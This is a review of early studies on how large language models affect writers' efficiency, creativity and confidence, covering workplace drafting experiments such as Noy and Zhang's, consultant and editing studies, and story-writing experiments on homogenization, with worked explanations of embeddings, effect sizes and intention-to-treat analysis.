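# Effects of large language models on writers' creativity, confidence and efficiency: a review of early studies

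## What is measured when people write with a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes or edits text on request. The best-known LLM product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, researchers have given such tools to office workers, students and storytellers, and compared their writing and their feelings about it with those of people who wrote without them. Most of these studies concern efficiency, creativity or confidence. These are everyday words, and two studies can use the same one for quite different measurements.

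### Ideas, drafts and edits

Suppose a hospital's press officer has to write a 300-word press release about a new eye clinic. With *idea assistance*, she asks the model for five angles, and it suggests some such as shorter waiting times, a surgeon who grew up in the town, and patients no longer having to travel to the city. She picks the travel angle and writes every sentence herself. With *drafting assistance*, she pastes in the opening date, the number of appointments and a quotation from the director, and asks for the finished release, which she then only has to check and change. With *editing assistance*, she writes the whole release and then asks the model to cut it by a fifth, correct the grammar and make the opening plainer.

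This division into ideas, drafts and edits resembles a model of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. In their model, writers plan, translate thoughts into prose and review the result, while monitoring when to switch. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to sort AI writing tools. Ideas belong to planning, drafts to translating and edits mostly to reviewing. Flower and Hayes did not mean a fixed order, and writers don't follow one in practice. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023), emerging writers moved back and forth between the activities as they used a chat window with ready-made requests, such as one for another paragraph and one for a critique. The categories also overlap. Chakrabarty and colleagues count rewriting a paragraph as translating,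 though in the press officer's case it would be editing.

To measure the effect of one kind of help, an experimenter has to limit participants to it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, built an editing mode in which ChatGPT had a hidden instruction to polish the participant's sentences and add nothing new. In their drafting mode, ChatGPT wrote a first version before the participant wrote anything. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, divided the work further into ideation, outlining, drafting and editing. In one arrangement, the model did all four steps and the student could only accept or reject the output. In another, the student supplied the idea and outline and the model did the rest. In the last, the student and the model shared every step. A result for one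 of these arrangements is weak evidence about the others.

### Efficiency, creativity, confidence

Efficiency combines the time a piece takes with its graded quality, because people can save time by writing less carefully. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave professionals short workplace tasks, such as writing press releases. They asked people how long each task had taken and also saved a snapshot of the text every minute. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Three graders read each piece, and the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.44, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A single grade is therefore not a very reliable measure of one press release's quality, but the average over hundreds of releases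 is more reliable because the graders' individual tastes partly cancel out.

Researchers usually split creativity into *novelty*, how far a piece departs from what readers expect, and *usefulness*, how well it serves its purpose. A short story's purpose is less clear than a press release's, so Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had to adapt the idea. For novelty, judges rated how novel, original and rare each story was. For usefulness, they rated how appropriate it was for its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. Each score was the average of three ratings from 1 to 9. This definition of "useful" comes close to "marketable", and a reader who values strange, unpublishable stories might well score them differently.

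Ratings like these apply to one text at a time. To find out whether many texts resemble one another, researchers turn to *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* then compares two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

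The top half is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. In the bottom half, |a| is the length of the list taken as an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A toy embedding might have only three numbers, standing for sea, danger and humour. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such readable labels.) A storm story gets (4, 3, 0), a pirate story (3, 4, 0) and a farce about a jewel theft (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of the storm and pirate stories is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. The storm story and the farce score 9 / 25 = 0.36, the pirate story and the farce score 12 / 25 = 0.48, and the average over the three pairs is 0.60. If the author of the farce then follows a model's suggestion and makes it more of a thriller,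 at (0, 4, 3), its two scores rise to 0.48 and 0.64, and the average for the set rises to 0.69. Judges may prefer the new version, but the three stories have become more alike, which researchers call *homogenization*.

Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the average embedding of all the others in its group and multiplied the result by 100. Scores for stories people wrote unaided spanned about 8 points, so a shift that looks tiny can be a fair part of the natural range.

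*Echoes in AI* (2025) argues that distances between embeddings mainly reflect topic and are too coarse for stories whose originality lies in the details of the plot. Counting shared words can also miss similarities, because two texts can tell the same story in different vocabulary. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) addresses this by specifying several measures in advance. It uses multiple embedding models, including one intended to capture style more than content, and measures of overlapping word sequences. A result is more convincing when these measures agree than when it rests on only one.

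Confidence is a self-rating of what psychologists call *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do a given task. What the rating measures depends largely on the wording of the question. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they would be in future writing tasks if they could work in the same mode again. For someone who had just used ChatGPT, this measured confidence with the tool. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, measured confidence without the tool by asking people before each new request to the model how confident they were, from 1 to 7, that they could complete the task "on your own". The two kinds of confidence can move in opposite directions. In a pilot with 13 participants, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) found that average confidence was 82.2 among people with full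 AI help and 61.8 among those with none, but one participant who was used to writing with AI accounted for much of the low figure. The paper suggests that full help may build confidence in writing with AI rather than in writing independently.

Some studies measure confidence with a questionnaire instead of a single question. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) adapts items from health psychology, where researchers ask people whether they could keep to a diet despite obstacles. In one of the adapted items, writers say whether they could manage to write even if they had to rethink their entire way of writing. The paper also measures *ownership*, the feeling of being the author of a text, partly with a slider that runs from "Me" to "AI". A writer can be confident of producing a good text with a model without feeling that the text is theirs.

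### What an experiment can isolate

People who use ChatGPT differ from the start from people who do not, so comparing the two groups would tell us little about the tool's effects. A *randomized experiment* assigns the tool at random. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in skill, age, patience and everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the tool. The participants who do not get the tool form the *control group*. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and the control group signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent time registering.

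In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students wrote one 1,000-word story unaided on the first day and another with ChatGPT on the second, and total time fell by 36.2%. No student wrote a second story unaided, so practice may explain part of the drop, as Hosanagar and Ahn point out. Students were randomly assigned to different divisions of labour with ChatGPT, so the comparisons between those arrangements are sound.

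Li and colleagues' study needs even more careful reading because participants chose whether to use AI. Each was offered a randomly selected type of AI help, with randomly selected pay for the job, or could write alone for $3. Less confident writers valued the help more, so those who used ChatGPT probably differed from those who declined it. The analysis adjusts for confidence, pay, age and several other factors, but unmeasured differences could still affect the results.

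To compare results in minutes with results in grades, researchers express both as an *effect size* in standard deviations. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the control group averaged 27 minutes and the group with access to ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, which they report as 0.75 SD. One SD was therefore about 15 minutes (11 / 0.75). If the times followed a bell curve, the average person with access would have finished sooner than about 77% of the control group. If everyone in the control group had taken between 25 and 29 minutes, the same 11-minute difference would have been an effect of many SDs. An effect size shows how large a change is relative to the ordinary differences between people, but not whether the change matters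 in practice.

Having access to a tool is different from using it. The share of people offered a tool who go on to use it is called *uptake*. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, uptake was 80%, and between 10% and 20% of the control group also used ChatGPT without being offered it. The standard analysis, called *intention to treat*, compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of who used the tool. Dropping the people who turned it down would bring back the self-selection that randomization was meant to remove. However, intention to treat dilutes the estimated effect of using the tool. Access raised use by about 60 to 70 percentage points, so if the offer affected time only through use, the 11-minute difference between the groups implies a saving of about 17 minutes (11 / 0.65) for people whose use depended on the offer. An employer deciding whether to buy licences may care more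 about the 11-minute estimate, while the 17-minute estimate is more useful to a press officer who has already decided to use the model.

### Text, writer and body of texts

Even a well-controlled experiment can show effects only on the outcomes it measures. Discussions of AI and writing often conflate three questions: whether the text is better, whether the writer is better, and whether the whole body of texts is better.

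Blind grades can show whether the press officer's release improved, but not whether she became a better writer. To find that out, researchers must have her write another release without the model and compare it with the work of a colleague who never had the model. This *unassisted test* is harder to arrange, and many experiments end when participants submit the assisted text. Noy and Zhang followed up with their participants after two weeks and again after two months, but with survey questions rather than a new writing task. Confidence ratings can't replace the test, because someone may feel less able after watching a model write fluently, or feel more able, without any change in skill.

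Measuring how varied a body of texts is requires comparing writers with one another. If press officers at thirty hospitals ask the same model for an angle, they may all write about patients who no longer have to travel. Each release may be better than what its author would have written alone, but a health reporter would have one story where there might have been ten. Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in fiction, where judges rated stories written with AI help higher, but the stories resembled one another more. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found the pattern more widely. People with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure rests on six comparisons from four studies, so its exact size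 is uncertain, though it stayed negative when any one comparison was left out.

Whether similarity between texts is a drawback depends on the genre. Press releases are easier to use when they all put the date and telephone number in the same place, but few people would want short stories to be so uniform.

### From autocomplete to the studies of 2026

Before ChatGPT, most people met language models as autocomplete. Google's Gmail first offered Smart Reply, a choice of short ready-made answers to an email, and later Smart Compose, which suggested how to continue a sentence as the user typed. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported that the feature saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week. One of the paper's tests of a good suggestion was whether it matched, word for word, what the person had written. By that standard, the ideal tool saves keystrokes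 without changing the text, so the test does not measure creativity.

*CoAuthor* dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT. Its 63 writers produced 1,445 stories and essays with suggestions from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. They accepted about 72% of the suggestions they saw and still wrote about 73% of the text themselves. Once ChatGPT was available, anyone could ask in plain words for a complete draft, and the research questions changed. Noy and Zhang ran their experiment in January and February 2023 on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Chakrabarty and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, with 17 emerging writers. In the two experiments on creativity and confidence that came out in mid-2024, people recruited online each wrote one short piece. Li and colleagues recruited 379 people, and Doshi and Hauser recruited 293. Doshi and Hauser's stories were exactly eight sentences long, and GPT-4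 supplied the ideas for them.

By 2025 there were enough studies for large reviews. Reza and colleagues drew on 109 papers from 2018 to 2024, and Holzner and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025. The experiments of 2026 tend to study longer pieces of writing or examine the writing process more closely. Park and colleagues tracked each exchange between 302 people and GPT-4.1 as they worked on an essay. *Supporting Without Taking Over*, from November 2026, has about 400 participants. A recent paper may still test an older model. Hosanagar and Ahn's two-day experiment with 285 students also came out in November 2026, but the students used ChatGPT 3.5.

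## Workplace drafting experiments: time and quality

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang ran a writing experiment in which 68% of the people offered ChatGPT had never used it before. Much of the later research on AI and office writing builds on this experiment by borrowing its design, quoting its figures or debating how far they apply to real jobs.

### Two tasks, with ChatGPT offered in between

Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals and managers (a little over 40%), and averaged about ten years' experience in their occupation. Each did two writing tasks that suited the occupation and took 20 to 30 minutes. A grant writer might write a cover letter for an application, a manager might write a delicate email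 about a restructuring, and a data analyst might plan an analysis to help a company decide which customers should get push notifications. Most participants said they had done similar work before and found the tasks realistic.

All participants did the first task before hearing about any tool. Half of them then registered for ChatGPT, received some guidance on it and learned that they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The first task measured each person's starting point, so Noy and Zhang could compare how much people changed as well as their final results. This was useful because the ChatGPT group happened to start slightly ahead, with an average grade of 3.77 out of 7 compared with 3.63 for the other group.

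Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for quality, which gave them a reason not to hand in careless work. One scheme paid $1 for each grade point on each piece. Another added $3 for any piece that earned a 6 or a 7. The time savings were about the same under both schemes, even though the second rewarded excellent work much more heavily.

On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less than the control group's 27, a reduction of about 40%. Grades rose by 0.45 SD. The average grade was 4.53 with access to ChatGPT and 3.80 without, and after subtracting the ChatGPT group's initial lead, the gain was about 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale. Graders also marked writing, content and originality separately, and all three rose by similar amounts. A graph in the same paper shows an overall gain of 0.41 SD instead of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range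 of values that fit the data) from 0.23 to 0.59. The improvement is clear, but the estimate of its size is not precise to two decimal places.

In the ChatGPT group, 11% of participants dropped out, compared with 6% of the control group. If the people who left would have struggled with ChatGPT, the results would overstate its benefits. Noy and Zhang recalculated the effects under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and the main findings held.

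To separate quality from time, Noy and Zhang required about a fifth of participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In this arm, access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 SD, but the result was not statistically significant. The arm had only about 90 people, and the ChatGPT and control groups already differed in their first-task grades. ChatGPT might have helped more here than elsewhere, because 15 minutes is little more than half the time unaided writers normally took, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it did.

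Noy and Zhang ran another small test of whether people wanted ChatGPT for quality as well as speed. After the second task, they showed 30% of the ChatGPT group the text these participants had written unaided for the first task, and let them revise it. Of these, 19% replaced their own text with ChatGPT's and 17% used ChatGPT to edit it. Noy and Zhang take this as a sign that participants thought ChatGPT improved their work. That seems fair for the 36% who used it, but nearly two thirds kept what they had written.

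### From the offer to the use

Counting people shows why the saving from using ChatGPT was larger than the 11 minutes saved by those who were offered it.

Take 100 people with the offer and 100 similar people without it. Suppose 80 of the first hundred use ChatGPT, and 15 of the second hundred use it anyway. Then about 15 people in any hundred would use it with or without the offer, 20 would not use it in either case, and for the remaining 65 the offer decides the matter. The hundred people with the offer save 11 minutes each on average, or 1,100 minutes in total. If the whole saving comes from those 65, they save about 17 minutes each. In general:

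effect of use = effect of the offer / change in the share of people using the tool

If the change in use was between 60 and 70 percentage points, the saving was about 16 to 18 minutes (11 / 0.70 to 11 / 0.60). Dividing the 0.45 SD gain in grades by the same range gives 0.64 to 0.75 SD.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance made the two groups comparable. This looks broadly right, although the ChatGPT group contained slightly more employed people and more human resources professionals.
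- The offer affected time only through use. This would fail if, for example, the guidance on ChatGPT made people hurry even when they wrote everything themselves. The control group's own sign-up task rules out the nuisance of registering as a cause, but not every other one.
- The offer did not put anyone off who would otherwise have used ChatGPT. It is hard to see why it would have.
- One participant's use did not change another's results, which is a safe assumption for strangers working online.

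Even if all of this holds, the estimated saving of 16 to 18 minutes applies only to people who used ChatGPT because they were offered it. Those who declined might have saved less time with it, perhaps because they had good reasons to decline. However, Noy and Zhang found that the decision to use it was unrelated to salary, years of experience or first-task grade, so those who declined were not obviously the best or worst writers.

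### Who gained, and who did the writing

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT narrowed the gaps between workers, though it could have widened them if able people had got more out of it. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, so the first grade predicted the second less well in the ChatGPT group. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades stayed at about the same level. Both saved about 10 minutes.

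Low scorers tend to do better on a second attempt in any case, because some of them were unlucky on the first. The control group also included unlucky people, so comparing the groups accounts for this.

The gap in grades between weaker and stronger writers seems to have narrowed because many participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no change, rather than because weaker writers learned from it. In the ChatGPT group, 33% reported submitting its first output unedited, and 53% reported editing it. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most of them for two minutes or less. Much of the editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who stayed active for longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark some raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored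 no higher on average than the raw output.

Two people who submit nearly the same machine-written draft will get similar grades however well each of them writes, and that alone would pull the correlation towards zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT replaced effort on these tasks, but it gives little reason to think that the participants' own skill improved.

The lack of a correlation between editing time and grades is only weak evidence that editing was useless, because people may have spent longest on the drafts that most needed repair. The comparison with unedited ChatGPT output is more convincing. However, most participants were using ChatGPT for the first time, on a short task for a fictional client, and experienced users might improve the output more.

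In their working paper of March 2023, Noy and Zhang reported that 68% of the ChatGPT group submitted its first output without editing, compared with 33% in the later version. Neither version explains the difference. A larger sample can't account for it, since the ChatGPT group grew only from 215 people to 218. Noy and Zhang may have changed how they sorted the answers, for example by counting someone who filled in a placeholder as an editor, but that is a guess. The later figure is the better one to quote. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) combines unedited and slightly edited texts and describes them as the majority, which both versions support.

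The correlations also differed between the versions. They were 0.49 and 0.25 in the working paper, so the narrowing was already present but looked less complete.

In the working paper, participants without ChatGPT said they spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. That implies at least eight or nine minutes of editing out of 17, but the snapshots that Noy and Zhang took each minute showed only about three minutes of activity after pasting. Participants probably counted reading the draft, and perhaps rewording their requests, as editing, while the snapshots could only pick up changes to the text itself.

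Noy and Zhang found that the people who gained most from ChatGPT were those whose first piece was poor overall. They also tested whether it would especially help people with good ideas but clumsy prose, since it could supply the skill they lacked. Using both self-ratings and the graders' separate marks, they compared people whose writing was weak relative to their other skills with people whose writing was relatively strong, and found no clear difference in how much their grades rose.

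### Back at work

Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group said they had used it in their job in the past week, against 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. The gap stayed at about 15 percentage points, so a single short introduction to ChatGPT still made a difference two months later. Response rates were high, at 92% and 83%. However, use was self-reported, and Noy and Zhang did not measure whether ChatGPT made work on the job faster or better.

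The users rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 3.66 out of 5 after two weeks, down from 4.4 during the experiment. They had tried it on tasks including recommendation letters, customer requests and rough drafts of emails. About a third of the non-users said ChatGPT was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge their writing required. One described that writing as "unique [and] specific to [their] company products."

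This complaint matches the main limits that Noy and Zhang list. Their tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is what ChatGPT did best. A short prompt could contain everything a participant needed to know, whereas a real assignment is often vague and depends on what the writer knows about the company. Nobody checked facts, so if a press release gave the wrong opening date for a new clinic, a grader had no way of noticing and could still have given it a 6.

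Noy and Zhang reply that asking participants to look up one or two facts would have felt artificial, and that checking the claims in open-ended research would have been too expensive. They accept that fact-checking will reduce the time saved, but think the gains were large enough that ChatGPT would still often be useful. In MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy likewise says the speed benefits are real, even if they are smaller once people have to check facts and write their own prompts.

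*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) goes further, arguing that laboratory studies tell us little about productivity in real jobs because they instruct people to use AI on a single task that usually suits it. The criticism of the tasks is fair, but the criticism of the instructions applies less well to this experiment, since participants had to register for ChatGPT but could then ignore it, and a fifth of the group did not use it. Noy and Zhang expected smaller effects in the real economy. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) provides early evidence for this, as office workers with Microsoft's Copilot finished documents only slightly faster, and the difference could have been zero.

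### Consultants and a convincing wrong answer

Unlike Noy and Zhang's study, an experiment with the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) included a task with a right answer. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, designed the tasks with the firm and analysed the data it collected. The 758 consultants first did a task similar to the experimental one unaided. They were then randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short overview of how to write prompts. The paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, but a working paper came out in September 2023, and the results concern the GPT-4 of that year.

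One 18-part assignment, to develop a new product and plan its launch, combined ideas and analysis with persuasive writing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the published study. The working paper gave a figure of more than 40%, which *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) and others repeat. None of these numbers measures the writing alone, because the graders marked ideas and analysis along with the prose.

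The consultants who had done worse on the first task improved by 31%, and those who had done better improved by 11%. The weaker participants also gained more in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the high scorers there became faster without producing better work. The difference could be because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5, or because the consultants' assignment was longer and more varied.

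The other assignment was a case about brand strategy. Consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, and the figures alone led to the wrong answer. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the prompt overview. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the hints in the interviews, and many consultants followed it. Dell’Acqua and colleagues write that people with AI were "19% less likely" to produce a correct solution. The drop is 19 percentage points if the two AI groups are averaged, or about 23% relative to the group without AI.

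Oddly, the group with extra guidance did worst. Harvard Business School attributes the failures to over-reliance. A lesson in prompting may have made people trust the output more, but the percentages alone can't confirm that.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks GPT-4 does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged frontier". Tasks on opposite sides can look equally hard to a consultant, and nothing in the output shows which is which. The idea is useful, but the experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-4 fails at real work, since the researchers chose the brand case because they expected AI to fail at it. A newer model might well find the clue in the interviews, and testing for the same failure would then require a different case.

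The finding that well-paid specialists failed to catch a wrong conclusion while working on material close to their daily jobs does apply to writing. A fluent memo containing that conclusion might have scored well if graders had ignored factual accuracy. The gains in graded quality from Noy and Zhang's experiment therefore apply most directly to texts where a mistake would do little harm or where someone checks the text before it goes out.

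### Revising an organization's letters

Editing should be safer than drafting, since the facts are already on the page. Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, using four Dutch business letters of 13 to 29 sentences. Three professional editors from one agency, each with more than 20 years' experience, revised the letters to make each one "a good letter", as instructed. ChatGPT then revised the same letters alone, so nobody in the study wrote with the model's help. The study was not a randomized experiment, and the researchers carried it out in late 2023 and early 2024.

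ChatGPT received three prompts. One was a simple request for a reader-friendly text. Another was a request for a rewrite at B1, the intermediate level on the European scale of language ability, which the editors also aimed for. The longest had eight steps, based on recordings of the editors at work and interviews with them. The steps began with finding the letter's problems and purpose, moved on to putting the main message first, and ended with using B1 language and doing a final check.

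Janssen and colleagues compared the versions closely and scored them with LiNT, a program that measures the readability of Dutch texts. The table gives some of the averages. Lower scores for unfamiliar words and clause length mean an easier text.

| | Original letters | Editors | Simple prompt | B1 prompt | Eight-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
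| Clause length | 9.88 | 8.49 | 10.40 | 7.23 | 8.18 |
| Personal pronouns | 106 | 135 | 96 | 142 | 130 |
| Factual errors introduced | – | none | yes | none | yes |

With the simple prompt, ChatGPT left the letters about as hard to read as before, and it changed their content. One letter told an employer how to apply for maternity benefit for a pregnant employee. ChatGPT's version opened with "Congratulations on the upcoming expansion of your team!", as if the employer were hiring someone. The employer had to apply between four and two weeks before the leave began, but ChatGPT presented both dates as the deadline. It also dropped the rule about when sick days count against maternity leave. The new letter had a friendlier tone and clearer headings, but an employer who relied on it could have made a mistake.

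The B1 prompt did about as well as the editors on readability and introduced no errors. The eight-step prompt did worse, even though it contained the same B1 instruction. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the errors arose during the earlier steps. That is plausible, but ChatGPT revised each letter only once per prompt, so each of its columns in the table is based on only four texts. Another run might have ranked the prompts differently.

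The readability scores also somewhat favour the B1 prompt, because LiNT gives better scores to text with short clauses and familiar words, which is exactly what a request for B1 language asks for. The scores could not reflect other things the editors did. One added an explanation that the leave gets longer if the baby arrives late. Another said that in a real job he would have asked the client whether to send the letter at all.

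In *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?*, Petrova (2026) concludes from this study that professional editors remain necessary. The results don't quite establish that, since a prompt of a few words did as well as the editors on four letters. But someone had to know to ask for B1 and check afterwards that the letters still stated the benefit rules correctly. An experienced editor could do this, but an office worker who types "make this reader-friendly" may not do either.

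### Repeating the experiments with newer models

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a trial with GPT-4o, a later model than those used in the experiments with professionals and consultants. Fitzpatrick and colleagues simplified the designs of those two experiments for 143 staff volunteers, who each chose a document task or a data task. All of them first did a shorter version of the task unaided, and the researchers then randomly selected who got the AI tool.

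In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's financial report. This was closer to reading and summarizing than to drafting a press release, but they did submit written answers. Two graders marked each one without knowing who had used AI. The group with GPT-4o took 33 minutes on average, 34% less than the control group's 50. The average quality score rose from 1.89 to 2.21, or 17%, though the gain was closer to 12% after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and unaided scores. The time saving is close to Noy and Zhang's 40%, but participants reported their own times and had a limit of 60 minutes.

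GPT-4o helped most when the answer to a question was in one section of the report. The group with AI did worse on questions that required gathering information from across the report. People with AI had also done worse on the brand strategy case, where the key information was scattered through the interview notes.

On the data task, staff analysed a large insurance dataset. The group with AI scored 32.3 out of 40 and the control group scored 36.5, and neither group was clearly faster. The control group had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, so the task compared AI with another tool rather than with no tool.

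As in the earlier experiments, people who began with low scores appeared to gain most on the documents task. Scores for those in the lower half who then used AI rose from 1.38 to 2.12, though some of that rise may be because low scorers usually do better on a second attempt. The comparison is cleaner for the upper half because figures are available both with and without AI. Their scores fell on the second task, which was longer and harder, from 2.72 to 2.05 without AI and from 2.67 to 2.28 with it. So GPT-4o also helped the stronger staff, whose scores fell by roughly 0.3 of a point less with it than without it.

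Legal work offers some evidence that quality gains have grown as models have improved. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its text on them. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on most tasks, whereas earlier studies with GPT-4 had found more modest gains. The tasks may have differed between the studies, though, so the better results can't be credited entirely to the models. Vincent AI's use of retrieved sources also partly addresses Noy and Zhang's concern about factual accuracy.

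Across the experiments it covers, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* finds that AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing, but that better quality is "not guaranteed". The Irish results fit that description. However, GPT-4o and o1-preview both date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. In *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, Lippens and Van der Linden (2026) registered a newer trial, which was due to run from 15 June to 20 July 2026. They planned to combine scores from four work tasks into one productivity measure and to analyse a memory task separately. The registration contains no results.

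## Story-writing experiments: creativity and similarity

The graders in the workplace experiments marked each text separately, so they could not have noticed whether the texts were becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser looked for such similarity in fiction by judging the same 293 stories twice, first one at a time and then as a set.

### Up to five ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser recruited writers in the United Kingdom through Prolific, without regard to skill. Each had to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. The researchers randomly assigned the setting (the open seas, the jungle or another planet) and the amount of help available from GPT-4. Of the 293 writers, 95 wrote alone, 100 could request one story idea, and 98 could request up to five.

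Each click sent GPT-4 the same request for a three-sentence summary of a story with the given setting. Writers could not change the request, reply to GPT-4 or paste the summary into their own text. GPT-4 supplied only ideas, but this was substantial help, since a three-sentence plot can provide much of the material for an eight-sentence story.

A separate group of 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some writers had received help. Most stories received between 11 and 13 sets of ratings. The table compares the two groups that could use GPT-4 with the people who wrote alone.

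| | One idea on offer | Up to five on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who asked for at least one | 82 of 100 | 93 of 98 |
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Enjoyment (points out of 9) | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Surprising twist (points out of 9) | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Similarity to the rest of the group (points out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The percentages correspond to gains of 0.31 points for novelty and 0.45 for usefulness when writers were offered five ideas. Unaided stories scored about 3.8 and 5.0 out of 9 on these measures. Readers also found the stories in the five-idea group better written and less boring, but no funnier.

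Participants who could request up to five AI ideas requested 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser suggest that several starting points let a story branch in more directions. A simpler explanation is that writers with several ideas can discard the weaker ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Before writing, participants took a test called the divergent association task. They tried to name ten words as different from one another as possible, and a program scored the list by the distances between the words' embeddings. "Cat" and "theorem" would score higher than "cat" and "dog". Writers with low scores gained most from GPT-4. With five of its ideas available, their stories rose by 10.7% in novelty, 11.5% in usefulness and up to 26.6% in how well written they seemed. Writers with high scores gained almost nothing. Their stories were already among the better ones,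 and GPT-4's ideas brought the low scorers' stories up to about the same level.

The gap between weak and strong writers also narrowed in the workplace experiments, but many people there handed in ChatGPT's text. Nobody could do that here, so a plot alone seems to be enough to help someone who lacks one. However, the test measures word association, not storytelling. The figures for low scorers also come from a line fitted through all the writers, so they depend on the assumption that the gain shrinks steadily as the score rises.

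Writers who could use GPT-4 did not notice these effects, and rated their own stories no higher for novelty or usefulness than those who wrote alone did. Writers who thought poorly of their own stories or scored low on the word test were no more likely than others to have asked for an idea. If writers decide when to seek ideas, those who would benefit most may not ask.

### How much more alike the stories were

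Stories by writers offered one idea scored 0.871 points higher than unaided stories for similarity to the rest of their group. This increase was 10.7% of the 8.10-point range of unaided scores. For writers offered five ideas, the increase was 8.9% of that range.

The similarity scores themselves rose by about 1%, from an average of 89.96 for the unaided stories. Wan and Kalman (2025) misread the percentage when they write, in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, that the scores rose by 10.7%.

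Neither way of putting it is very informative. Embeddings place almost any two English adventure stories close together, which makes 1% sound smaller than it is. The range, on the other hand, depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. The standard deviation is a better yardstick, and it can be estimated from the regression results that Wan and Kalman reprint. The unaided average has a standard error of 0.161, and multiplying this by the square root of the number of writers gives the spread of individual scores:

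SD ≈ 0.161 × √95 ≈ 1.57

0.871 / 1.57 ≈ 0.55 SD

On this estimate, the typical story in the one-idea group was closer to its group's average than about 71% of unaided stories were to theirs. For the five-idea group, the shift is about 0.46 SD, a moderate effect roughly as large as the gain in grades in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Most of the variety remains, because the offer of ideas accounts for only about 4% of the variation in similarity scores.

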